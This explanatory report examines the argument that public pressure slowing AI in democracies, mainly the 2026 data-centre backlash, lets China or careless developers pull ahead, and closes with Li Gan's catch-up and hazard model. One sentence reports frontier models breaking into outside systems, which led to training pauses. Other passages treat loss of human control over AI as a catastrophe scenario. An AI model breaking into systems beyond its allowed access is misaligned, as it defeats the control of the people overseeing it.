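# Public pressure to slow AI in democracies and the risk that rivals pull ahead

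## The argument and the terms it uses

The leakage argument is an objection to slowing artificial intelligence (AI) development in one country. People who make it claim that if voters, courts or lawmakers in a democracy restrain their own AI developers, the work will continue in China, in places with weaker rules or at less careful companies, and the world will be no safer. Some of them expect it to be more dangerous. The name comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push factories and their emissions into another.

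The argument matters in 2026 because of a backlash, meaning broad public opposition to AI or its infrastructure that turns into votes, lawsuits, laws or blocked projects. Basu (2026), in *Let data reign*, cites an Annenberg survey in which 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. President Trump responded with the leakage argument in a post on August 31, 2026, writing that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement" (reprinted in ABC News' *Let Data Reign*, 2026). Some pressure also comes from inside the industry, where more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to limit the pace of automated AI development, according to the Center for American Progress' think-tank report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

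### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American models by some months.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. The amount of computation used to train a model is a fair guide to how powerful it will be, so people who want to slow frontier AI often propose limits on compute. Local opposition to data centres affects compute directly, whether or not the opponents have frontier AI in mind.

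A lead is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of another in capability. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the administration's choice to head its AI talks with China, put the American lead at three to six months in April 2026, the Miami Herald reported. By late May he was describing China as "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. The catch-up time is the number of months a leader could stop completely before the follower drew level. It can be longer than the lead, because a follower that had been copying the leader would run out of things to copy.

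Leakage is activity that moves elsewhere when a restriction stops it in one place. The leakage rate is the increase elsewhere that the restriction causes, divided by the reduction at home. If a state blocks ten data centres and developers build four more elsewhere as a result, the rate is 40%.

A slowdown is unilateral when one country slows while its rivals continue, and coordinated when two or more rivals agree to slow together. Neither kind has to be a full stop. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance.

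### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Public pressure slows frontier AI in a democracy.
2. Rivals do not slow down to match.
3. The rivals therefore gain relative to the democracy.
4. The rivals are less careful, or would misuse the result.
5. So total risk rises.

Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth, because a slowdown also removes some risk at home. Total risk rises only if the slowdown adds more risk elsewhere than it removes at home. Suppose that a unit of frontier work carries a risk *h* at home and *f* elsewhere, and that the leakage rate is *L*. Stopping one unit at home then changes total risk by *L* × *f* − *h*, which is positive only when *f*/*h* is greater than 1/*L*. At a leakage rate of 40%, work elsewhere must be more than two and a half times as dangerous as work at home before the restriction does net harm. At 100%,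 any extra danger is enough. Nobody has reliable numbers for *f* and *h*, but the inequality means that the lower the leakage rate, the more reckless the rival must be for a slowdown to do net harm.

This calculation counts only the work that moves. A slowdown might also do harm when no work moves, because it uses up the leading country's advantage. A government whose companies are well ahead can order them to stop for some months when a model looks dangerous, which gives them time for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. With a rival close behind, the government would need to be far more certain of the danger before it gave the same order. On this view, an American slowdown without a durable international agreement narrows the gap between the countries and leaves less room to pause later, when a pause would matter most. Someone who holds this view can still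 want an agreement, just as a person can support treaties that shrink nuclear arsenals but oppose NATO scrapping all its warheads while Russia and China keep theirs.

The gap might not narrow, for at least three reasons. The rival could end up so far ahead that it has more slack than anyone had before. It could lose its reason for haste and slow down too. Or it could slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. Defenders of the argument partly accept the point about copying, but they expect the gap to narrow on balance and most of the rival's slowing to come early, when it matters less. Their judgement about these likelihoods could change with evidence on how much Chinese developers depend on American ones.

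### China, laxer jurisdictions and careless companies

The rival in these premises can be a country, a place or a company, and each version of the argument requires proof of a different claim.

| Premise | China | Laxer jurisdictions | Less careful companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure slows frontier AI | It must slow the American frontier as a whole | It need only block projects in one place | It must restrain careful companies more than careless ones |
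| 2. Rivals do not match | Chinese developers carry on | Other governments accept the projects | Careless competitors carry on |
| 3. Rivals gain | China closes the gap or takes the lead | Not needed: the same company can build elsewhere | Careless companies gain customers, staff or capability |
| 4. Less care, or misuse | Either is enough | Oversight is weaker at the new site | Careless companies take greater risks |

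In the China version, fear of misuse can be the whole basis for premise 4. Vice President Vance has worried that if America pauses over safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote this remark to criticise it in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Proof that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones would not address Vance's worry, which is about who holds the power.

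A dispute over data centres in Texas is a small example of the version about jurisdictions. Governor Greg Abbott paused new data centre projects there in 2026, and Trump called the pause a mistake because, as ABC News reported, "there are other communities that want it". Trump was talking about money. A data centre that moves from Texas to Ohio stays under the same federal rules, so the move would add to catastrophic risk only if oversight in Ohio were worse in some way that matters for frontier AI.

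The version about companies can hold within a single country. American labs compete fiercely with one another, as Chinese labs do, so a company that holds back may lose ground to a domestic rival long before it loses any to a foreign one. But a rule that binds all American companies equally doesn't give careless companies an advantage over careful ones at home. This version therefore requires pressure that affects some companies more than others, for instance those that care about their reputation.

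### Where the argument comes from

The reasoning predates the backlash. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016, models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on precautions. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team takes more care the larger its lead. The paper does not argue against slowing down, and it recommends less enmity and, in most situations, fewer competitors. Still, its result gives a reason to worry about a leader who lets the lead shrink. The worry became a public dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all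 key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Critics objected that the pause, though nominally global, would in practice have bound only the leading American lab and left China free to improve its chips and algorithms. On Bessent's estimate of April 2026, a six-month pause could use up the whole American lead unless Chinese progress slowed as well. A later letter from the institute has no fixed term. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, its more than 50,000 signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support.

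### Who holds what

Bessent stated the argument briefly on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which quotes the remark, points out that it rests on an assumption about China, so Chinese cooperation could in principle change the conclusion. The administration has since taken two small steps to test that assumption, neither of which commits anyone to slow down. Eight days after Bessent's remark, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. In November Bessent announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

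Other officials emphasize different parts of the argument. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which is close to asserting step 5. In Congress, the argument has supporters in both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wants to beat China by innovating faster and avoiding European-style regulation, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country behind on AI will be behind everywhere.

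Most campaigners for a pause accept that a unilateral one would fail. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, has a supporter who keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement with China and an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter quotes the activist group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China signs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not want any one country to stop alone and fall behind. The supporter adds that China has more reason than America to accept a pause because it is behind. If both countries slow down together, premise 2 is false and the leakage argument does not apply.

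Alexander's point is true of most of the movement, but not all of it. Some activists think that even a unilateral American pause would help, because rivals would lose the research they imitate, and Pause AI's website has urged individual countries to act immediately. More important for the backlash, a county that votes down a data centre imposes a unilateral restriction, whatever the campaigners intended, and its residents may never have heard of a pause treaty.

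The leading AI companies want others to slow down with them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the idea of coordinated pacing in 2026, and both paused training on new models after those models broke into outside systems in July. They largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause.

Some scholars reject the argument's assumptions about China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that American racing could provoke it to start. They warn that the rival could win such a race, that the race could set off a war, and that humanity could lose control of the AI. They want the United States to improve safety both alone and with others.

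### Whether the race has a finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that somebody will win the AI race, which gives the official statements much of their urgency. They argue that military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities, with no endpoint like the Moon landing that ended the space race, and that weapons developed by one country have always spread to others able to build them. In their view, a lead could become permanent only if the leader used it to disable the other side, by conquering it, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They want policymakers to admit it if this is what they mean by winning. In the economic contest, they see users who switch easily between models and few network effects, which are the advantages a product gains because many people already use it.

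Arbel and Tokson add that technical knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about the method. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those depend on factories, capital and know-how that can't be downloaded. Frontier AI is a mixture of the two cases, since its methods spread easily but it also needs advanced chips, which are hard to replicate.

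If they are right, the leakage argument is weaker. The United States could later regain a few months' lost lead, and if American advances speed up Chinese ones, slowing down at home would also slow China. Other parts of the argument still hold. A careless developer that reaches a dangerous capability a year after everyone else can still cause a disaster with it, and a temporary lead may still matter if it covers the months in which the most dangerous systems first appear.

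The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and a small lead compounds. They reply that technologies usually meet diminishing returns and that hardware and electricity will be the bottleneck, so a competitor whose own systems begin to improve themselves would soon catch up. Past returns from larger training runs are weak evidence here, because they come from a period when people did most of the research. One leading lab says the automation of AI development is already under way, and no one yet knows how large a head start it could give. Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they argue that deploying it before anyone can reliably align it would be reckless, and that the country that reached it first could lose as much as everyone else.

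## How public opposition slows AI in the United States

The leakage argument starts from the premise that public pressure slows frontier AI in a democracy. In the United States, most of that pressure falls on data centres, though lawsuits against AI companies add to it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the sequence that Republicans and AI executives fear: voters revolt over electricity bills, water and jobs, politicians of both parties turn against the projects, fewer data centres open, AI companies run short of compute, and investors begin to doubt the spending. There is plenty of evidence for the early steps, but much less that having fewer data centres slows frontier AI, which is the step that matters most to the leakage argument.

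### What people object to

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who opposed it strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Majorities in both parties oppose the data centres, but Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose them strongly (56% against 39%).

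Opposition has grown since then. The 61% in the Annenberg survey, from June and July, was up from 49% in March, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). The two March figures differ so much that the results must depend a good deal on how pollsters ask, so the 12-point rise within one series is better evidence than either figure alone. Americans' opinion of data centers changed over those months, but the share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

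When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Concerns about AI itself account for most of the rest. Axios cites a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

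Most opponents, then, would be content with a data centre that used less water, paid for its own power lines or opened in another county. Any slowing of frontier AI they cause is a side effect. Companies can also try to buy off these opponents with money, which would do little to satisfy someone who fears superintelligence. Meta, for example, has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it owns or plans data centres.

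### Ballots and moratoria

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for them. Nine of the 40 results were advisory votes. The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a less exact CNBC report that describes all 41 measures as proposals to restrict construction.

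Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several of its towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A developer blocked by a local ban can look for another site, so even 40 defeats don't amount to a national limit on compute.

The votes may matter more for their effect on politicians. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or limit construction (Khanna, 2026, *The great data centre slowdown has begun*). Nobody can say how many voters the issue swayed, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. But politicians had begun to change position before the election. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, boasted about a $20 billion Amazon project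 in 2025. During the 2026 campaign, while his Republican opponent was promising to halt data centres, he imposed strict new requirements on developers.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on new data centres, but New York was the first state to put one into force, on July 14, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Texas has since paused new projects too. Reports conflict over which state was first, and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) named Maine in April, after its legislature passed a bill to bar new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. She would have signed it with an exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's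 *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

New York's moratorium, ordered by Governor Kathy Hochul, stops one state department from issuing discretionary environmental permits to data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. It lasts until another department finishes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026). Projects whose state applications were already complete can go ahead, and so can facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Local permits are unaffected, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. Fortune's (2026) report that the state had "blocked the construction of any new large data centers" therefore overstates the order's scope.

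The order could still affect a lot of capacity. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests in the state's grid queue as of May 2026. However, filing a request costs much less than building a data center, and many requests never lead to one.

The proposed national moratorium comes closest to a deliberate slowdown of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. An opinion article in The Washington Times quotes its aim as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". After the midterms, the Alabama Reflector reported that some leading House Democrats were urging a national moratorium. President Trump would very probably veto one, given his attacks on the movement, so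 supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers or a different president.

### How much construction opposition has stopped

Three organisations count the data centre projects affected by local opposition, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch counts projects that were blocked or delayed. Its figures for early 2026 appear in *Q1 2026* (2026), and its second-quarter figures appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, a climate company, counts only projects that opposition has stopped, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Heatmap Pro, which surveys officials, filings and local media, has the largest estimate of cancellations, published in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

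| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, in Heatmap News | July–September | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |
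| Heatmap Pro, in Heatmap News | January–September | Cancelled | – | $260 billion |

Heatmap Pro's estimate of the value of projects cancelled in the third quarter is twice Relae's. It may still be too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Both trackers show a sharp rise in cancellations. Relae counted 16 in the quarter, up from seven a year earlier, and Heatmap Pro valued the quarter's cancellations at more than those of all 2025. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count, seven through formal denials and four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

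The $260 billion is about a third of the $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026, but opposition has not necessarily stopped a third of the build-out. The $800 billion is one year's spending, while a large campus can take several years to pay for. Some of the cancelled projects might also have failed for other reasons, and developers may have replaced others with new sites.

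Power capacity is a better guide to compute. Heatmap Pro found that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Data center backlash tests U.S. AI expansion* (2026). If all 25 projects would have been running by 2027 and nothing replaced them, the loss would be about 7% of the 2027 total. The cancellations of 2026 are more than twice as large in dollars, but many of those projects would have opened later, when the total will also be larger.

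### Grids, equipment and money

Data centres were running late before the opposition reached its present strength. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's projects due to open that year could face delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and opposition among the causes. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Given those build times, a project cancelled in the autumn of 2026 would mostly have added capacity in late 2027 or 2028, so the 2026 backlash can't explain much of that year's shortage.

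The causes of data centre delays are hard to separate. In June, *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) named access to electricity and local resistance as two big reasons why perhaps half of the year's projects would be late. Residents who fear higher bills may also oppose the power lines and plants that a project needs, so a delay that looks technical may be partly political. Conversely, if a town rejects a data centre that would have waited three years for a grid connection, the vote takes no computing capacity from AI companies during those three years. The rejection may even free transformers or a place in the grid queue for another project.

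Opposition has so far slowed the growth of data center construction but not stopped it. The property firm CBRE found record building in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of capacity vacant in the main markets (Vincent, 2026). CBRE now lists local approvals as a constraint, along with power and fibre. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* calls the cancellations and moratoria real but "not the whole story".

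A slowdown could also have financial causes. A stock market crash in November 2026 wiped out about $3 trillion, and Trump blamed the Democrats' election victory. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) blame weak revenue and point out that AI stocks were falling before the election. In mid-October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, then fell 17%.

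The dates support MacCarthy and Klaus's account of when the trouble began, but don't rule out an effect from the election. Opposition had been rising in the polls since the summer, so investors could have seen restrictions coming. Investors also haven't given up on AI. Anthropic had lowered its target valuation to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion, which MacCarthy and Klaus treated as a sign of doubt. But three days after their article appeared, Anthropic went public and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported.

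If weak revenue is the main cause, much of the slowdown would happen even without public opposition, and it would be wrong to attribute that part to the opposition. MacCarthy and Klaus accept that the backlash will slow construction. They cite one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that half of proposed additions are vulnerable to local pushback. Both estimates describe capacity at risk, and developers may still build much of it. MacCarthy and Klaus also think the opposition could help the companies. If the market can support only 100 new data centres and developers plan 1,000, local resistance may save them from building some of the other 900.

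### From lost capacity to lost months

A loss of compute is equivalent to a delay. Suppose that compute doubles every nine months and that opposition leaves the United States with 20% less than it would otherwise have had. Compute must then grow by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, to make up the loss. That takes log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32 doublings, or about 2.9 months. In general, if *s* is the share lost and *T* is the doubling time, the delay is *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)).

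| Share of compute lost | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.4 months | 1.8 months |
| 20% | 1.9 months | 2.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |

A given loss of compute causes a shorter delay when compute is growing fast, because growth makes up for the loss sooner. If compute doubles every nine months, the 7% loss from the 2025 cancellations would cause a delay of about one month.

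The share in this formula is a share of all compute, not just new construction. If compute doubles every nine months, it grows 2.52-fold in a year, so the year's additions are 1.52 times the starting amount. If opposition stops 20% of those additions, total compute at the end of the year is only 12% lower, a delay of about 1.7 months.

The delay grows if opposition keeps reducing the rate of construction. Suppose the doubling time for compute lengthens from nine months to twelve. After a year, compute has doubled once, which would have taken nine months at the old rate, so it is three months behind. After two years, it is six months behind. A lasting slowdown in construction would therefore matter more than one-off cancellations, and it is harder to detect.

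None of this necessarily delays frontier models, because AI companies can shift compute between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Suppose a company uses 30% of its compute for training and then loses 20% of its total compute. If it takes the whole loss out of its other work, training continues at full speed, but service slows, prices rise or the company runs fewer experiments. If it takes the whole loss out of training to protect its customers, training compute falls from 30% to 10% of the original total. With compute doubling every nine months, that is a delay of more than 14 months.

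MacCarthy and Klaus expect developers to move scarce compute from training new models to serving customers, which brings in the revenue. They argue that the scarcity will make new models more expensive and rivals less able to pull ahead. They also think that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. However, a company that believes a better model will win the market has good reason to protect its training compute. The prediction will probably fail for a company whose managers expect AI to speed up AI research, since the next model is worth far more to it than what customers will pay.

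Developers can also use better algorithms to get more from the compute they have, and they may find capacity abroad. So if companies protect frontier training, the 2.9 months in the example will probably overstate the delay to it. A full 2.9-month delay to frontier training would be serious, because Bessent estimated in April that the American lead was only three to six months.

### How the race argument is used against opponents

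Technology companies used the race with China to resist regulation long before towns began to vote on data centres. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements on the same theme. Leading the Future, a political committee launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies it believes would help China.

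OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster and to relax copyright rules on training data. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

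Commercial motives don't make the argument false, and Transformer has an interest too, since its main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI and has close links with Anthropic. A better reason to be cautious about the argument is that people have used the race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter controls on chip exports so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Citing the race can't settle a policy question without showing how the policy would change China's position.

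Commentators now make the same appeal against the movement opposing data centres. Salo (2026), in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*, argues that the United States could lose the AI race by failing to build the infrastructure, even if its engineers stay ahead. Quaglione (2026), in *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*, draws a comparison with rare earths. The United States once produced much of its own supply at the Mountain Pass mine in California, but by 2000 the mine had drastically scaled back and American industry depended on China for more than 90% of its needs.

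The comparison is a fair warning that lost industries can be hard to rebuild. But Quaglione names cheap Chinese producers among the causes of the mine's decline, along with environmental concerns and regulation, so the case doesn't show what local opposition can do by itself. He also wants companies to meet conditions on water, data and the grid in return for public support, which is close to what many opponents ask for.

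The companies seem to doubt that the race argument will persuade residents. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Axios that developers must "answer the mail on issues like electricity and water". Executives privately admitted to Axios that they couldn't find a message that would shift opinion fast enough. Polls about local construction offer them little guidance, because a person can tell Gallup that they oppose a data centre nearby and still want the United States to build one somewhere else. To find out whether people would accept slower AI if China gained as a result, a pollster would have to ask them directly and vary how likely the Chinese gains are. Without such a poll, neither side can claim that the public has accepted or rejected the leakage argument.

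### Chinese influence on the protests

Some critics of the movement claim that China is encouraging it. Salo writes that recent disclosures indicate China, Russia and Iran are working to stir up opposition in American communities. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, has accused Chinese propagandists of a coordinated push to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. In her Washington Times article, Lilla Nora Kiss points to CodePink, an American activist group with ties to a businessman said to have links to the Chinese Communist Party. She also objects to two Chinese experts appearing at a forum on AI risk that Sanders hosted in April.

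These allegations need to be judged separately, because a state that runs fake accounts is interfering covertly and a Chinese scientist who speaks at a public forum in Washington is not. Even if Kiss describes CodePink's connections correctly, they don't show that Beijing directs the group's campaign against data centres. More than 230 other groups, including Greenpeace, have called for a pause on construction.

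Even if the covert efforts are real, they show little sign of having had much effect. Salo, Kelly and Kiss offer no evidence that foreign messages changed a vote or stopped a project. The reasons people gave Gallup were mostly about water, power, pollution and local life, and total opposition hardly varied by age, race, education or income. Residents also have grievances of their own, such as deals that developers struck with local officials without consulting the public. Salo calls the opposition homegrown as well as "externally sown", and accepts that the public's concerns are legitimate. She mainly recommends that companies and officials win people over by showing them what they would gain.

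## What happens to a lead when the leader slows down

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models that relationship with a leader and a follower. In most of the debate, these are the United States and China.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

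The follower's own research raises its capability by an amount *a* each month. It also gains from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and knowledge through publication, copying, staff moves or theft. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the capability gap each month, so when the gap is *G*, the follower's capability grows by *a* + *δG* each month.

Suppose the leader stops completely when the gap is *G*₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*), which gives

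*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Gan compares this with the raw lead, which is the lead while both sides are moving. A follower that keeps pace with the leader moves at speed *a* + *δG*₀, so the raw lead is *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). The catch-up time is longer, because the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

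*T*/raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

With no diffusion, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. The more the follower depends on the leader, the higher the ratio.

Gan takes the lead and the catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. At that value, diffusion supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader stops. In this example, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and needs more than eight for the second half.

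Gan inferred the 80% figure, rather than measured it, from two judgements: how long the lead is and how long China would take to catch up. The figure is sensitive to both. If the lead is four months and catching up still takes a year, diffusion must supply 94% of China's progress. If the lead is eight months, 58% is enough. Anyone who doubts that China gets 80% of its progress from American sources should also doubt that it would need a year to catch up.

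In the fuller version of the model, where compute grows and AI speeds up AI research, the diffusion share is 81%. Gan also tries lower shares while keeping the follower six months behind. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.1 months at a share of 61%, 7.6 months at 41%, and 6.0 months with no diffusion. A follower with no diffusion but as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

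### Slowing down without stopping

Public opposition is more likely to slow American developers than to stop them. If the leader keeps advancing at speed *v*, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. As long as *v* is at least *a*, the follower never overtakes, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy and must rely mostly on its own research. If *v* is less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader finishes first.

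In the example with a six-month lead, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's normal speed, so the leader could slow by almost 80% and stay ahead, though with a smaller lead. If the leader runs at half speed, Gan's equations give a lead that settles at about 4.5 months. The catch-up time, which is how long the leader could later stop before being caught, falls by over two-fifths, from 12 months to 6.8. Looking only at the lead could therefore understate the effect of a lasting slowdown. This supports the worry that slowing early leaves less room to pause when a pause would matter most.

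In the fuller version, a leader that normally spends half its compute on capability research must keep spending at least 0.86% of its compute on it to be sure of staying ahead. This threshold is low because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's normal pace at the same capability and date, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The leader can therefore match the follower's pace with 0.131², or 1.7%, of its usual research compute, which is 0.86% of its total compute. If the leader spends only 0.5% of its compute on capability research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

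The threshold would be much higher against a stronger follower. If the follower's own research ran at half the leader's pace, the threshold would be 12.5% of all compute by the same calculation.

### From the lead to the danger

Staying ahead affects catastrophic risk only if it changes how dangerous the technology is, so Gan also models that danger. The scenario starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The leader's compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Because AI speeds up the research, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

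The catastrophe is a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. Its probability in a given month depends on three quantities:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is capability. *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, which accumulates every month. *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the usual 5% of compute multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. If the leader stops capability research and adds that compute to safety, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard by about 0.11.

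Slowing down therefore has two opposite effects. The leader reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months there.

At full speed, the leader on its own has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The follower starts six months behind, never slows down voluntarily, and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. When both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%.

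Gan compares several rules that a government could impose on the leader while the follower races:

- A pause stops capability research for 12 months and gives its compute either to safety research or to customers.
- Compute floors reserve minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers, which leaves little for capability research.
- A safety floor raises safety research to 25% of compute at the expense of customers and leaves capability research alone.
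- A model lag lets developers use only models of a certain age to help with AI research.
- A risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard, so the leader slows just enough to stay below the cap and moves the freed compute into safety.

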